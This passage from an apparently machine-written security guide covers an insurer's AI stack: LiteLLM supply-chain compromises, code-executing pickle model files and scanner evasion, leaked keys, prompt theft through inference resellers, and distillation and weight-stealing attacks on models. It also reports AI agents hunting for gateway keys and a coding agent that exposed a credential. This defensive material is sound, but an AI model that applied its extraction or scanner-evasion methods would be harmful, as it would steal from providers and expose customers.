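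The insurer can avoid some of this work by installing fewer packages. In May 2026 attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, the main store for JavaScript code, and two on PyPI. One was the official package for connecting to models from the French company Mistral. LiteLLM connected to Mistral's models through its own short piece of code instead of that package, so the attack did not affect it.

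### Build stages and short-lived credentials

In March, a scanner that only needed to read code apparently ran where it could also reach publishing credentials. Isolated build stages prevent this by running each stage on its own temporary machine, with only the files and credentials its task requires. If the scanning stage had held only the source code, TeamPCP's malware would have found no publishing credentials there.

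The insurer can build its monthly classifier in the same way. One machine trains the model and has no signing credentials. A second tests the model file, and a third signs it if the file passes. This limits the damage from one bad package on the training machine. It's much less useful against someone who can rewrite the instructions for every stage, as LiteLLM's attacker could in October.

Short-lived credentials limit what a thief can steal. PyPI's Trusted Publishers system gives a named release job a token that expires within minutes, so the developer doesn't have to store a permanent one. This would have made the March theft much harder to exploit. It didn't stop the October attack, because the attacker ran the genuine release job, which received its token as usual.

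If LiteLLM's master key had expired after 30 days, it would have stopped working in June, months before it was used to begin the October attack. The March attack also depended on credentials that should already have been cancelled, since Aqua had known about the February theft for more than two weeks when TeamPCP moved the tags. The insurer should make one person responsible for cancelling each exposed key and then trying it to make sure it fails. This test takes a minute, and it would have revealed LiteLLM's mistake in May.

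The October attack also shows a weakness in rules that require two people to approve a release. GitHub can check that two accounts approved it, but one attacker can hold the tokens for both. Requiring approval from a physical device is stronger because a remote attacker can't copy the device, as long as the accounts they can steal can't remove the requirement. At the insurer, nobody should do everyday work from an account that can change the release rules.

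### What a signature proves

A publisher signs a file digitally with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether it has changed since. LiteLLM began signing its Docker images after March. In *What we are changing after October 21*, published on 30 October, it acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version, so a customer who checked the signature that morning would have found it valid.

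LiteLLM replaced the signing key two days after the attack. It advises customers to trust the old key only on images that it published before version 1.107.0.

Since 15 November it has used keyless signing, which leaves no stored key for a thief to copy and use elsewhere. For each release, the public service Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate naming the running job, and the signature goes into a public log. Customers can also require the signature to come from an exact repository, job and branch, so that a signature from any other job fails.

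Keyless signing probably would not have stopped the October attack. The attacker changed the genuine release repository and then ran its release job, so the certificate would have named the right job. LiteLLM's guide says only that verification identifies who signed the image.

Two other checks would have caught it. GMO Flatt Security compared the PyPI package with the public source code for the same version and found three files in the package that were not in the source. The build records for the Docker image also listed the source repository as "Berri-AI/litellm", when the real one is "BerriAI/litellm". A program that compares the two names would detect the extra hyphen, which an engineer could easily overlook.

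Build provenance, a signed record of which source code went into a file and which process built it, makes the second check routine. After the March attack, LiteLLM announced plans to add it. An attacker with an owner's token could have defeated both checks by putting the malicious code into the real repository, but that repository is public, so outsiders could have noticed the change before the release.

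### Model files that run code

A downloaded model can be as dangerous as a software package. Suppose the insurer downloads a model from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, to read text from photographs of invoices. Opening the file that contains the model's weights may run a program, even though the weights themselves are only numbers.

The usual cause is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object. Some of them name a function for Python to call, which is useful when the object is complicated. An attacker can name the function that runs operating system commands and give it a command that copies the machine's passwords to his server. Python runs the command while loading the file, before the model processes any input.

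Older files from PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, contain pickles. Many people also save small classifiers as pickles, so the insurer's own fraud classifier may be one. If it is, an intruder who replaced it could run commands on the server that scores claims, as well as pass false claims.

The safetensors format avoids the problem by leaving out the instructions. The file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights, and the rest of the file contains the numbers. A program that reads the file copies numbers into memory and has nothing to execute. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the format's code in 2023 and found no flaw that would let a file run commands.

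This narrows the risk but leaves several gaps. A safetensors file does not describe how the model uses its weights, so a separate program has to do that. Some models on Hugging Face come with their own Python code, which a common loading library will run if the user turns on an option called "trust_remote_code". An engineer who turns it on is running a stranger's code, which can be harmful even if the weights file is safe.

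Other parts of a model can also be a security risk. In 2024, researchers found that llama-cpp-python, a package for running language models, could execute commands hidden in a text template inside the model file. Few people would have thought of the template as code, because its purpose was to arrange the user's messages. The developers have since fixed the flaw.

Safetensors suits neural networks, whose weights are large blocks of numbers. If the insurer's fraud classifier is a collection of decision trees, the insurer should save it in a plain data format supported by the library that built it, such as XGBoost's JSON format.

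### Safe settings and scanners

Some libraries try to make risky formats safe by restricting what a file can do. PyTorch's "weights only" setting limits which functions a pickle may call, and it has been on by default since version 2.6, released in January 2025. That version also fixed a flaw that could let a malicious file run commands even when the user had turned the setting on.

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) examined how well such protections work in the frameworks used to build models and the hubs used to share them. Most frameworks and hubs addressed only part of the risk, often leaving the rest to the user. In frameworks that advertised security settings, the researchers found six previously unknown vulnerabilities that let attackers run any code they chose through a model file. Their survey found that users tended to trust a setting because its makers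 presented it as secure. They concluded that choosing a particular file format does not guarantee safety.

Security advisories from 2025 for two libraries show that a careful engineer could ask for protection and not know it was off. Keras, which people use to build neural networks, has a "safe mode" for refusing files with embedded code. Before version 3.11.3, it ignored this setting without warning when the file was in an older format. The skops library exists partly to share models without pickle, but before version 0.13, one of its functions silently switched to a pickle-based loader when it received a different kind of file. The insurer should treat Keras 3.11.3 and skops 0.13 as minimum versions, since researchers continue to find flaws in loading code.

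Scanners are another partial defence. Hugging Face scans uploaded files with tools such as Picklescan, which looks for calls to dangerous functions. A scanner that works from a list will miss a harmful function that isn't on it. Attackers can also exploit differences between how the scanner and the loader read the same file.

In February 2025, the security firm ReversingLabs described two malicious models on Hugging Face that Picklescan had failed to flag. Their pickle files were damaged, but the harmful instructions came before the damage. Python follows pickle instructions in order, so it would have run the attacker's code before reaching the damaged part and reporting an error. Later that year another firm, JFrog, reported three more ways past Picklescan, one of which was to give the file a misleading extension. Picklescan's developers fixed all three, but a clean scan is still weak evidence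 that a file is safe.

### Accepting the next package

The insurer needs a procedure that an engineer can follow without remembering these cases. The table applies such a procedure to a routine upgrade of the gateway to LiteLLM 1.107.0.

| Step | What the engineer does | Result on 21 October |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Records why the insurer needs the upgrade and whether it fixes a flaw that outsiders could use | Routine, so no need to hurry |
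| Wait | Leaves ordinary releases for seven days and then looks for warnings | Stops the upgrade, because the release disappears the same day |
| Signature | Checks the file against the publisher's exact identity | Passes |
| Source | Unpacks the file without running it, compares it with the public code and checks the repository in the build record | Finds three extra files and the wrong repository name |
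| Trial | Runs it on an isolated machine with fake keys and no open route to the internet | Blocks and records an attempt to contact an unknown address |
| Pinning | Saves an internal copy, with the version and hash of every dependency | Not reached |
| Release | Installs it on one server first and keeps the old version ready | Not reached |

For an urgent security fix, the engineer skips the wait and does the next three steps the same day, and a second engineer reviews the results. The source comparison then matters most because, without the wait, it is the first step that would have stopped this release.

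The trial is less reliable because some malware waits for days, or does nothing if it detects signs of testing. The October malware also checked a file every hour for further code to run. That file was empty when researchers looked at it, so a short trial would have shown only part of what the malware could do.

One upgrade can change 40 dependencies, and nobody will compare them all by hand every month. The insurer can automate the waiting period, the hash checks and the search for unexpected startup files. Engineers can then focus on reviewing packages that run near customer records or the gateway's keys.

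### Accepting the next model

For the invoice reader, or any other downloaded model, the procedure is:

1. Confirm the publisher's exact account name, since a look-alike name is easy to register. Record the hash of every file.
2. Choose a version in safetensors format if there is one. Leave "trust_remote_code" off unless an engineer has read the accompanying code and saved a copy of the version they read.
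3. If the model exists only as a pickle, convert it on a temporary machine with no network connection, credentials or customer data. Keep the new safetensors file and destroy the machine. A malicious pickle could still change the weights during the conversion, but the new file would contain only data.
4. Scan all the files, including templates and settings. Reject the model if the scanner finds something or cannot read a file.
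5. Update the loading library, then run the model under an account that can read invoices and nothing else, with no outgoing internet access.
6. Test it on invoices whose contents the insurer already knows, including some from small repair firms and some with poor photographs.
7. Sign the approved files and store them internally. The production server should check the signature and hash each time it loads the model, and should never download a newer version by itself.

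The third step would take an engineer perhaps half a day, so choosing a different model may be quicker. None of the seven steps would reliably find a trigger that a dishonest publisher had trained into the weights. The insurer should therefore never release a payment solely because the model read a particular amount on an invoice.

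## Protecting keys, servers and conversations, including those held by outside providers

An insurer that installs only clean software can still expose its customers' conversations through a wrong setting, or through the outside company that runs its assistant's language model. Microsoft (2026) ranks gateways and similar software among the most powerful parts of an AI system because they combine credentials, access to data and permission to run code. But in two of the largest recent exposures, the owners had left the data where strangers could fetch it without attacking a gateway.

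### Conversations left in the open

302.ai sells access to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and many other models through one account. In August 2026, researchers at the news site Cybernews found that anyone could open one of its storage folders on Microsoft's Azure cloud. According to Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files*, the folder contained 17.6 million files totaling almost 23 terabytes. Pictures, video and sound made up nearly all of that volume. The folder also held over 144,000 chat logs, a more serious exposure, and some of them included home addresses and birth dates.

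Some of the logs came from a manufacturer's customer support chatbot. Its users had probably never heard of 302.ai, just as the insurer's policyholders won't know which company runs the assistant's model.

Cybernews found the folder on 2 August, told 302.ai on 11 August and saw that the folder was closed on 8 September. Cybernews has no evidence that criminals downloaded anything, but only 302.ai could check, provided it had kept a record of downloads.

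Chat & Ask AI is a phone app that passes questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but stores the conversations itself. A researcher who goes by Harry found that its database, which ran on Google's Firebase, was misconfigured. Fox News reports that he could access about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. He examined about a million, so the larger figures rely on his word. The app's publisher, Codeway, had not responded to Fox News before the story ran.

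The setting let outsiders gain the same access as a logged-in user, and the database let any logged-in user read everyone's chats. At the insurer, too, authentication would be little use without authorisation to limit what each user can see.

### Keys in logs and public code

Keys often leak through records that engineers keep for good reasons. In March 2026, LiteLLM reported a fault in how its gateway logged guardrails, which are filters that customers add to check requests. If a filter returned the whole request, the gateway could log all of it, including the header that carried the sender's key. Administrators who could see the spending logs could then read the key, as could anyone with access to the customer's monitoring system. The company listed the duration of the fault as unknown. At the insurer, a dozen engineers might use the monitoring system but have no reason to hold the gateway's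 keys.

An encrypted log can still be unsafe to publish. The OECD's *Flaw in Major AI APIs Exposes Hidden Reasoning and Sensitive Data* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, describes a weakness in services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Researchers used weaker models to recover hidden reasoning from encrypted blocks, and found keys and passwords in logs that were already public. The insurer should treat every transcript of its assistant's work as confidential, including the parts its own staff can't read.

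Programmers also publish keys by accident when they share code. An employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, put one on GitHub in 2025. It gave access to at least 60 private models, some apparently trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025). The security company GitGuardian had warned the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian alerted xAI's security team. The code was removed from GitHub within hours. Deleting published code does not cancel the keys in it, as LiteLLM's forgotten master key later showed.

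Such lapses are common. Wiz examined 50 leading AI companies in 2025 and found that 65 per cent had leaked working secrets on GitHub, as ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets* (2025) reports. In half the cases, Wiz's warning went unanswered or never reached the company. The insurer can avoid missing such warnings by publishing an address for security reports and assigning someone to monitor it.

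### Controls on servers, keys and spending

The most urgent control is to make sure that nobody can open a server or storage folder without logging in. Stevens, whose decoy logged searches for open models, advises owners never to leave a language model on the internet without authentication. The insurer should keep a list of its gateways, model servers, databases and storage folders, including test copies. Each week, a program outside the company's network should try to open each one without logging in and raise an alarm if it succeeds. This check costs little and would have found 302.ai's folder. It misses any server not on the list, so the insurer should also scan its own internet addresses for anything unexpected.

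Each application needs its own key, which should give access only to the models it uses. The gateway can also refuse the key if a request comes from an unfamiliar machine. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* (2026) describes a case, investigated by the internet company Cloudflare, in which attackers had a token that worked from any address and had no limit on its request rate. In one hour, they made about 400 attempts to copy databases, though Cloudflare did not confirm that any succeeded.

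Limits on keys sometimes block legitimate requests. In February 2026, LiteLLM's gateway rejected requests for a new Anthropic model for about three hours, even from keys with permission to use all of Anthropic's models, because one of its internal lists was out of date. An engineer under pressure to restore service might hand out a key without limits. To avoid this, the insurer should have a quick procedure for adding one model to one key.

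Spending caps limit the damage when a key leaks anyway. In a 2024 test, the security firm Permiso deliberately posted an Amazon cloud key on GitHub. Within minutes someone was using it to run a sexual role-play service, which made more than 75,000 successful calls to language models over two days. KrebsOnSecurity's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024) reports that none of the real victims Permiso had studied had turned on full logging. Amazon's standard logs left out prompts and answers, so those companies could not see what the thieves were doing with their accounts.

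A cap also creates a small risk, because the assistant stops answering customers once a thief has used up the day's allowance. The insurer should set an alarm at perhaps half the cap, so that an engineer has time to replace the key before the service fails.

### One leaked key, with and without limits

Suppose the assistant and 11 other applications, including tools that draft letters and summarise phone calls, use the insurer's gateway. The engineer who installed the gateway gave them all its master key because that was quickest. Together the applications handle 10,000 conversations a day, and the gateway stores the text for 90 days. The assistant makes 5,000 calls a day to its model at 2 cents each, or $100 a day, so the insurer could give it its own key with a daily cap of $200. These figures are invented, except for the thief's 37,500 calls a day, which is the rate Permiso recorded.

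| What the thief gets | Shared master key | The assistant's own limited key |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Every model from every provider | The one model that the assistant uses |
| Stored conversations | As many as 900,000, from all 12 applications | None |
| Further access | New keys that he creates for himself | None |
| Cost to the insurer over a three-day weekend | $2,250, or more if he works faster or chooses dearer models | At most $600, including the assistant's normal use |
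| Use from his own computer | Works | Fails, if the gateway accepts the key only from the assistant's servers |
| Work for the insurer afterwards | A new key in 12 applications, a search for keys that he created, and new keys from every provider | One new key in one application |

The difference in cost is small compared with the 900,000 conversations. A shared key also makes the investigation harder, because investigators can't tell from the logs which of the 12 applications leaked it.

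Real gateways can expose more than this one. Wiz points out that a LiteLLM gateway may hold keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Azure and Gemini at once. It may also have permissions in the owner's cloud account and connections to internal tools. Attackers seem to know this. In records that Amazon captured with decoy servers in October and November 2026, AI agents searching for keys prioritized gateways that could store several providers' credentials. Amazon could not verify all the successes the agents recorded.

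The limited key protects less if the thief gets into the assistant's server, because he could read live conversations there without any key. Nobody should use the master key for ordinary work. The insurer can keep it in a secrets manager, a locked store that records each time someone takes out a key.

### Less text, for less time

The assistant's model never needs a password. To fetch a policy record for the model, the application should log in to the database with its own credential and return only the result. Developers sometimes paste keys into a model's instructions for convenience. The key is then sent to the provider with every conversation and may stay in several sets of logs.

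A filter can remove text that looks like a key before the gateway logs a request or sends it out. It will recognise the standard pattern of an Amazon key, but it will miss a password that someone made up or a private sentence about chemotherapy. The filter also needs testing under load. In September 2026 a LiteLLM customer's gateways crashed repeatedly because the software had begun masking credentials in its records of failed requests, and the masking routine roughly doubled the size of the records with each retry. A supporting database was unreachable at the time, so the gateway logged the growing record in full on every request, and one process reached 61 gigabytes of memory.

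The insurer should also delete conversations sooner. If the gateway in the example kept text for seven days instead of 90, a thief with the master key would find at most 70,000 conversations instead of 900,000. But companies often discover intrusions late, as Equifax did after about 76 days. An investigator with only a week of text could not reconstruct what had leaked two months earlier. A reasonable compromise is to delete the text after a week but keep a record of each request for a year, showing the time, the application, the key, the customer's internal number and the amount of data. That is enough to find out whom the insurer has to warn.

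Finally, the application should check that every request for stored data comes from a customer entitled to see it. It should take the customer's identity from the login, never from a number in a web address or from text the model wrote. An engineer can test this in ten minutes by creating two fictional customers, logging in as one and requesting the other's conversations. The test should run automatically before each release because one careless change could remove the check.

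### An intrusion at the provider

These controls cover only the insurer's own systems. In November 2026, Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, learned the risks of relying on an outside provider, the inference company Fireworks AI. Fireworks ran open models that wrote some of the answers in Notion's assistant. It also sorted users' questions into categories for Insights, a feature that shows companies how their staff use AI.

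UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026) relays Notion's announcement. Fireworks told its partners on the evening of 2 November that someone had gained unauthorised access, and the intruder was at first believed to have reached only artificial test data. Notion disconnected from Fireworks the next morning anyway and deleted the files it kept there. On 6 November Fireworks warned that the intruder might have real customer records, and a confirmed list followed on 8 November. The stolen data included transcripts of conversations that Notion had sent for Insights. Notion began writing to customers on 9 November.

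Notion estimated that the breach affected less than 1 per cent of workspaces, the shared areas where customers keep their documents. Most of the records did not include the author's name or workspace number. However, the records contained everything people had typed, so any password pasted into a chat was readable.

Fireworks said that someone used internal credentials without authorisation to access the environment variables of a limited number of customer accounts. Environment variables are settings that a program reads when it starts, and they often include keys. Citing TechCrunch, UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats* adds that the intruder reached the company's development system through its cloud provider and also took payment information and some datasets. The two descriptions are compatible, since the intruder could have used a stolen credential to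 enter the cloud account. The breach was Fireworks' second data leak in two months.

Notion was right to disconnect while the official account still mentioned only test data, because waiting for certainty would have taken another five days. The insurer's own plan should call for the same early disconnection and name the person who can switch the assistant off. The insurer should also find out where copies of its conversations go. Notion's transcripts leaked from a feature that counted and sorted them, and an insurer could easily make a similar copy to learn which questions customers ask most.

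Even a supplier that never handles a conversation can cause a breach. OpenAI used the analytics company Mixpanel to track activity on the website for its developer accounts. On 9 November 2025, Mixpanel discovered that an attacker had exported customer data. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating but did not share the affected data until 25 November. OpenAI told the public the next day. The data included names, email addresses and rough locations, but no chats, passwords or keys.

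In December, OpenAI corrected its post to say that the breach had affected some ChatGPT users as well as developers, though it says it had notified all of them in its first round of notices. It stopped using Mixpanel. Names and email addresses are enough to write a convincing fake message from OpenAI, and for those 16 days customers did not know about the theft and so could not watch for one.

The insurer's contracts should require each supplier to report a suspected intrusion within a day, even if the supplier doesn't yet know what the intruder took, and to send the affected records as soon as it identifies them. But a contract can't make a supplier notice a theft, and a study of inference providers in 2026 found several that apparently had not noticed thefts.

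### Two million marked prompts

From July to November 2026, HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, and his team sent nearly two million test prompts to AI providers to learn what happens to a prompt after it leaves the customer. Each prompt contained canaries, planted items that no legitimate system has reason to touch. Some were credentials, such as a working key to an empty Amazon account, and others were web addresses or links to private code.

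The method depends on using each canary only once. The researchers created a new key or address, put it into one request, sent the request to one provider and recorded the route. They then watched for anyone using the key or opening the address. Because the canary existed nowhere else, its use showed that someone had seen that request or a copy of it.

Many requests pass through several companies, so a single hit on a canary may not show which company leaked it. Suppose that resellers A and B both send requests to hosts X and Y. If someone uses canaries that went through A to X and through B to X, but none that went to Y, the leak is probably at X. If the canaries used went through A to X and through A to Y, A is the likely source. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* reports that Moore made this kind of comparison by sending identical requests to the same model through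 different resellers.

The most serious finding was that attackers had apparently broken into at least three hosting companies. In the worst of these cases, they stole about 200 Amazon keys in late October, according to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*, and none of the three companies knew of a breach until Dragos told them. The attackers tried some keys within hours. They looked for stored files and passwords, tried to switch on language models, and created user accounts to keep their access. Moore concluded that the attackers were copying traffic where it entered the provider's systems, because the provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model ran.

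Moore also found resellers that read and kept customers' prompts without breaking into anything. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* says the resellers used the marketplace's ordinary logging functions. People who later used the canaries had received data from some of these resellers.

Many services offer "zero data retention", a promise not to store a customer's prompts or the model's answers. Systems belonging to a Chinese AI laboratory opened the planted addresses from more than half of the requests sent to its models between July and October, and from about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or zero retention. The privacy settings therefore gave no visible protection. Root.cz's *Výzkumník posílal AI přihlašovací informace a pak kontroloval jejich zneužití* identifies the laboratory as MiniMax and says that data reached it through AtlasCloud,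 Novita, StreamLake and OpenRouter. Some US companies that hosted its models had passed the requests on.

Opening an address is weaker evidence than using a stolen key. A program might open every link in a prompt automatically, to read the page or check it for malware. This is a less likely explanation for addresses opened months after a single request, or for the one that turned up in a company's internal chat in China. MiniMax's terms may explain part of it. *What you're actually connecting to when you deploy OpenClaw* (dstreefkerk, 2026) quotes a clause that lets the company use confidential information for "improving algorithms or enhancing services" without breaking its duty of confidentiality. A customer who ticks a privacy box at a reseller may never see that clause, and Moore says a privacy flag "only binds the first hop".

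### What canaries cannot show

An untouched canary is very weak evidence that nothing was stolen. A thief may copy a million prompts and try only the few keys that look valuable, or sell them all to someone who waits a year before using them. Some copied conversations, such as one about a burst pipe, contain nothing that can raise an alarm. Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026) note in *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* that organisations have little visibility once plain text reaches an outside model service. The count of three compromised hosts is therefore a minimum.

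The study also doesn't establish how much real traffic leaked. The theft rate of 0.01 per cent (about 200 stolen keys from two million prompts) is a misleading guide, because the thefts were concentrated at a few companies and the attackers probably copied more than they used. Dragos says the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests as well. This is an inference, but a strong one, since those requests went through the same machines.

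A hit also does not identify the person responsible. In November the attackers' tools included ARTEX, a free program that uses AI to carry out break-ins. Amazon thinks, with moderate confidence, that the agents hunting for gateway keys also ran on ARTEX, but anyone can download it. Dragos mapped roughly 2,000 routes, partly by reading error messages that had passed back through several companies, but hundreds of those routes included a system it could not identify.

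The insurer can run a small version of the experiment on its own provider. It should put the canaries in separate test requests, because the assistant might repeat one to a real customer. If a thief tries a random one in every fifty of the keys he copies, 150 canaries give about a 95 per cent chance that he will use at least one. A thief who copied traffic for only two days would miss any canary sent on other days, so the insurer should send a few every day. It can also leave canary credentials in its training scripts and the gateway's settings. Whoever receives the alarm should treat any use of a canary as an intrusion and start replacing real keys.

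### How the companies replied

OpenRouter, which gives developers access to hundreds of models through one key, said nobody had breached its own systems. It removed three providers, warned customers who might be affected and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints until they pass new checks. Some of those withdrawals were only a precaution, according to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*. OpenRouter also plans to use Dragos's canary method.

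That magazine reported that nobody had named the three providers. But ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* cites OpenRouter's statement and names them as Together AI, Phala and Novita. IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商* names the same three.

Each of the three described a different failure:

- Together AI said that an AI coding agent had exposed a credential for its code on GitHub. An outsider used it to download stored samples of prompts from June and July.
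- Phala said that an attacker had broken into a server that handled OpenRouter's requests for a DeepSeek model on 21 and 22 October, and perhaps until 8 November.
- Novita said that a routing mistake had sent some requests for MiniMax's models to MiniMax itself between 28 May and 11 November.

A fourth company, Atlas Cloud, voluntarily withdrew its models while it completed security tests. Novita described a mistake, not a break-in, so the three companies that OpenRouter removed may not be the three that Dragos believes attackers entered.

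The protection needed depends on the explanation. Together AI could not have lost the samples if it had never stored them. Phala's attacker was on a server that handled live requests, so a promise to store nothing would have done little to protect them. Novita's customers needed to know where their requests were actually being sent.

### Own servers, a direct contract or a reseller

Moore's first recommendation is that companies run models on their own machines. The insurer already does this with the model that reads photographs of invoices, so pictures of medical bills never leave its network. Doing the same for the assistant would remove the outside provider and all its suppliers, but it would give the insurer another server to secure. Zenity Labs' *Scanning for AI* warns that the usual programs for running models are easy to find because they use predictable addresses and return identifying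 details in response to any request. It also warns that many don't require a login. A company that runs such a server badly could be worse off than one with a careful provider.

With a direct contract, the insurer has only one company to question and one policy to read, but it should still read that policy, because even the leading providers differ in how long they keep data. Business Today's *Zero retention vs data logs* compares OpenAI, which offers businesses zero retention, with Anthropic, which in 2026 announced a plan to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days. Anthropic says it needs the data to detect attacks spread over many requests. A court can also override a promise to delete. *For Survivors Using Chatbots, ‘Delete’ Doesn’t Always Mean Deleted* (Torek, 2025) describes how a US federal court ordered OpenAI in 2025 to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, including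 ones that users had chosen to delete.

A reseller offers one bill and a wide choice of models, often at a discount. Encryption protects a request only between one company and the next, so each company on the route can read all of it. Research on these intermediaries, reported by Coin Insider, found no mechanism in use to prove that customers receive the answer the model gave. A dishonest intermediary could therefore insert a request for the insurer's assistant to send an email. A very low price can also be a warning, as Kaspersky says that some very cheap resellers rely on stolen accounts and credit cards.

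OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* also make the customer responsible for reviewing the data practices of every model provider it uses. If the insurer has to use a reseller, it should name the hosts it will accept and turn off automatic switching to others, even though the assistant will then fail when those hosts do.

A rough calculation can help the insurer choose between a direct contract, a reseller and running the model in-house. At $100 a day, the assistant's model costs $36,500 a year under a direct contract. A reseller with a 30 per cent discount would save $10,950. If a leak of conversations cost the insurer $4.99 million, the average in IBM's survey, that saving would be worthwhile only if the reseller raised the yearly chance of a leak by less than about 0.2 percentage points. If running the model in-house cost $140,000 a year for machines and staff, the extra $103,500 over the direct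 contract would be worthwhile only if it lowered the yearly chance of a leak by at least 2.1 percentage points.

Nobody can measure these probabilities so precisely, and the Dragos study does not provide them. But the first threshold is so low that the discount looks like a poor bargain for text about customers' claims. The second is harder to judge, and a company that handled mainly medical records might reasonably decide to pay. The sensible choice for this insurer's assistant is a direct contract that limits retention in writing, bans passing requests to other companies without consent, and sets a deadline for reporting intrusions.

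The insurer can also send the provider less data. To answer the question about the warped floor, the model needs only the policy wording and a description of the damage, so the application can leave the customer's name, address and bank details out of the prompt and add them to the email afterwards. This would take a developer a few days, and it reduces the harm from a leak at any company that handles the prompt. The customer may still type her own name or describe an illness, so the assistant's first message should ask her to leave out anything the question doesn't require.

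## Limiting what an attacker can learn or evade by querying a model

An attacker can send a model inputs and study its answers without stealing a key or breaking into a server. This may let the attacker copy the model, find out whose records were used to train it, or learn how to get a false claim past it. The insurer ranked copying and the exposure of training records last among its threats, and trial and error by claimants much higher. How much it should spend on stopping each attack depends on what the attack can achieve from the model's answers alone.

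### Training an imitation

The simplest way to copy a model is to collect many of its answers and train another model to give similar ones. Developers call this distillation, and often use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. It doesn't require access to the original's weights or design. In *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024), researchers made cheap, accurate copies of the models behind paid services from OpenAI and Cohere, which turn text into lists of numbers for search engines. They started from freely available language models and trained them on the services' outputs.

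In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying its Claude models on a much larger scale. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giants accuse Chinese rivals of mass data theft* (2026) reports that OpenAI had made similar accusations to US lawmakers earlier that month. Tangermann's *Anthropic Furious at DeepSeek for Copying Its AI Without Permission* describes an earlier complaint from Google that people had queried its Gemini model up to 100,000 times to copy it.

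Later figures were larger. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* cites Anthropic's June figure of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June by operators affiliated with Alibaba. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributes more than 151 million to Alibaba between May and July. The two periods overlap, so the figures should not be added. The September report also attributes more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot over the same three months, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days.

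The copiers mainly wanted Claude's reasoning, the steps it writes out before an answer, because a student model learns more from those steps than from the answer. One company sent over 12,000 test requests, each trying a different way to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful methods in a larger campaign. Over ten days, Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers as its own model's, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

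These accusations come from a competitor and are based mostly on its own records. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI gave them some support in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba. How much the copying helped is less certain. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls quantity a crude measure of impact and points out that training on a teacher model's answers sometimes makes the student model worse. Anthropic replies, in effect, that its own experiments produced large gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected.

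A limit on each account does little against such a campaign, because the February figures average only about 670 exchanges per account, which an ordinary customer could easily reach. Anthropic therefore looks for links between accounts. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* lists repeated wording, payment methods and the timing of requests among the clues, and reports that Anthropic sometimes bans accounts within two hours of a campaign's start. Anthropic has also restricted which accounts and models can reuse a piece of hidden reasoning, and added a two-stage filter for attempts to extract it.

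Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that the new methods cut the data harvested by 90 to 99 per cent. Nobody outside the company has audited that estimate, and it covers only Anthropic's own service, so copiers may have moved to other providers. Anthropic also gave up revenue on trillions of tokens of traffic, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. (A token in this sense is a word or piece of a word, and has nothing to do with access tokens.)

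The filter can also block honest customers' requests. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* puts its false-positive rate, the share of innocent requests it blocks, at less than 0.1 per cent. If the insurer's provider used a filter with a rate just under that, it could block up to five of the assistant's 5,000 daily calls. Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests since 24 September, to make repeated probing expensive.

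The three US agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers given to people suspected of copying the model. The insurer shouldn't do this, because giving a wrong answer about cover to a wrongly suspected customer would do more harm than letting someone copy a correct one.

A claimant would find it much harder to imitate the insurer's fraud classifier than a public chatbot, because collecting 10,000 training examples would require filing 10,000 claims, each tied to a policy and a bank account. An employee or repair firm that can see the classifier's scores on a screen could collect examples much faster.

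### Calculating a model's weights

An imitation reproduces a model's behaviour, but an attacker can sometimes calculate part of the model itself. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of two commercial models by querying them. A language model first reduces its input to a list of hidden numbers. The last layer multiplies these by a table of weights to get one score for each token in the vocabulary:

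scores = **W** × hidden numbers

The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, while the width, or count of hidden numbers, is usually a few thousand. The attack exploits that difference.

Take a tiny model with two hidden numbers and three tokens, in which the third score is always the sum of the first two. Three prompts might produce these scores:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 2 | 1 | 3 |
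| Prompt B | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Prompt C | 3 | 3 | 6 |

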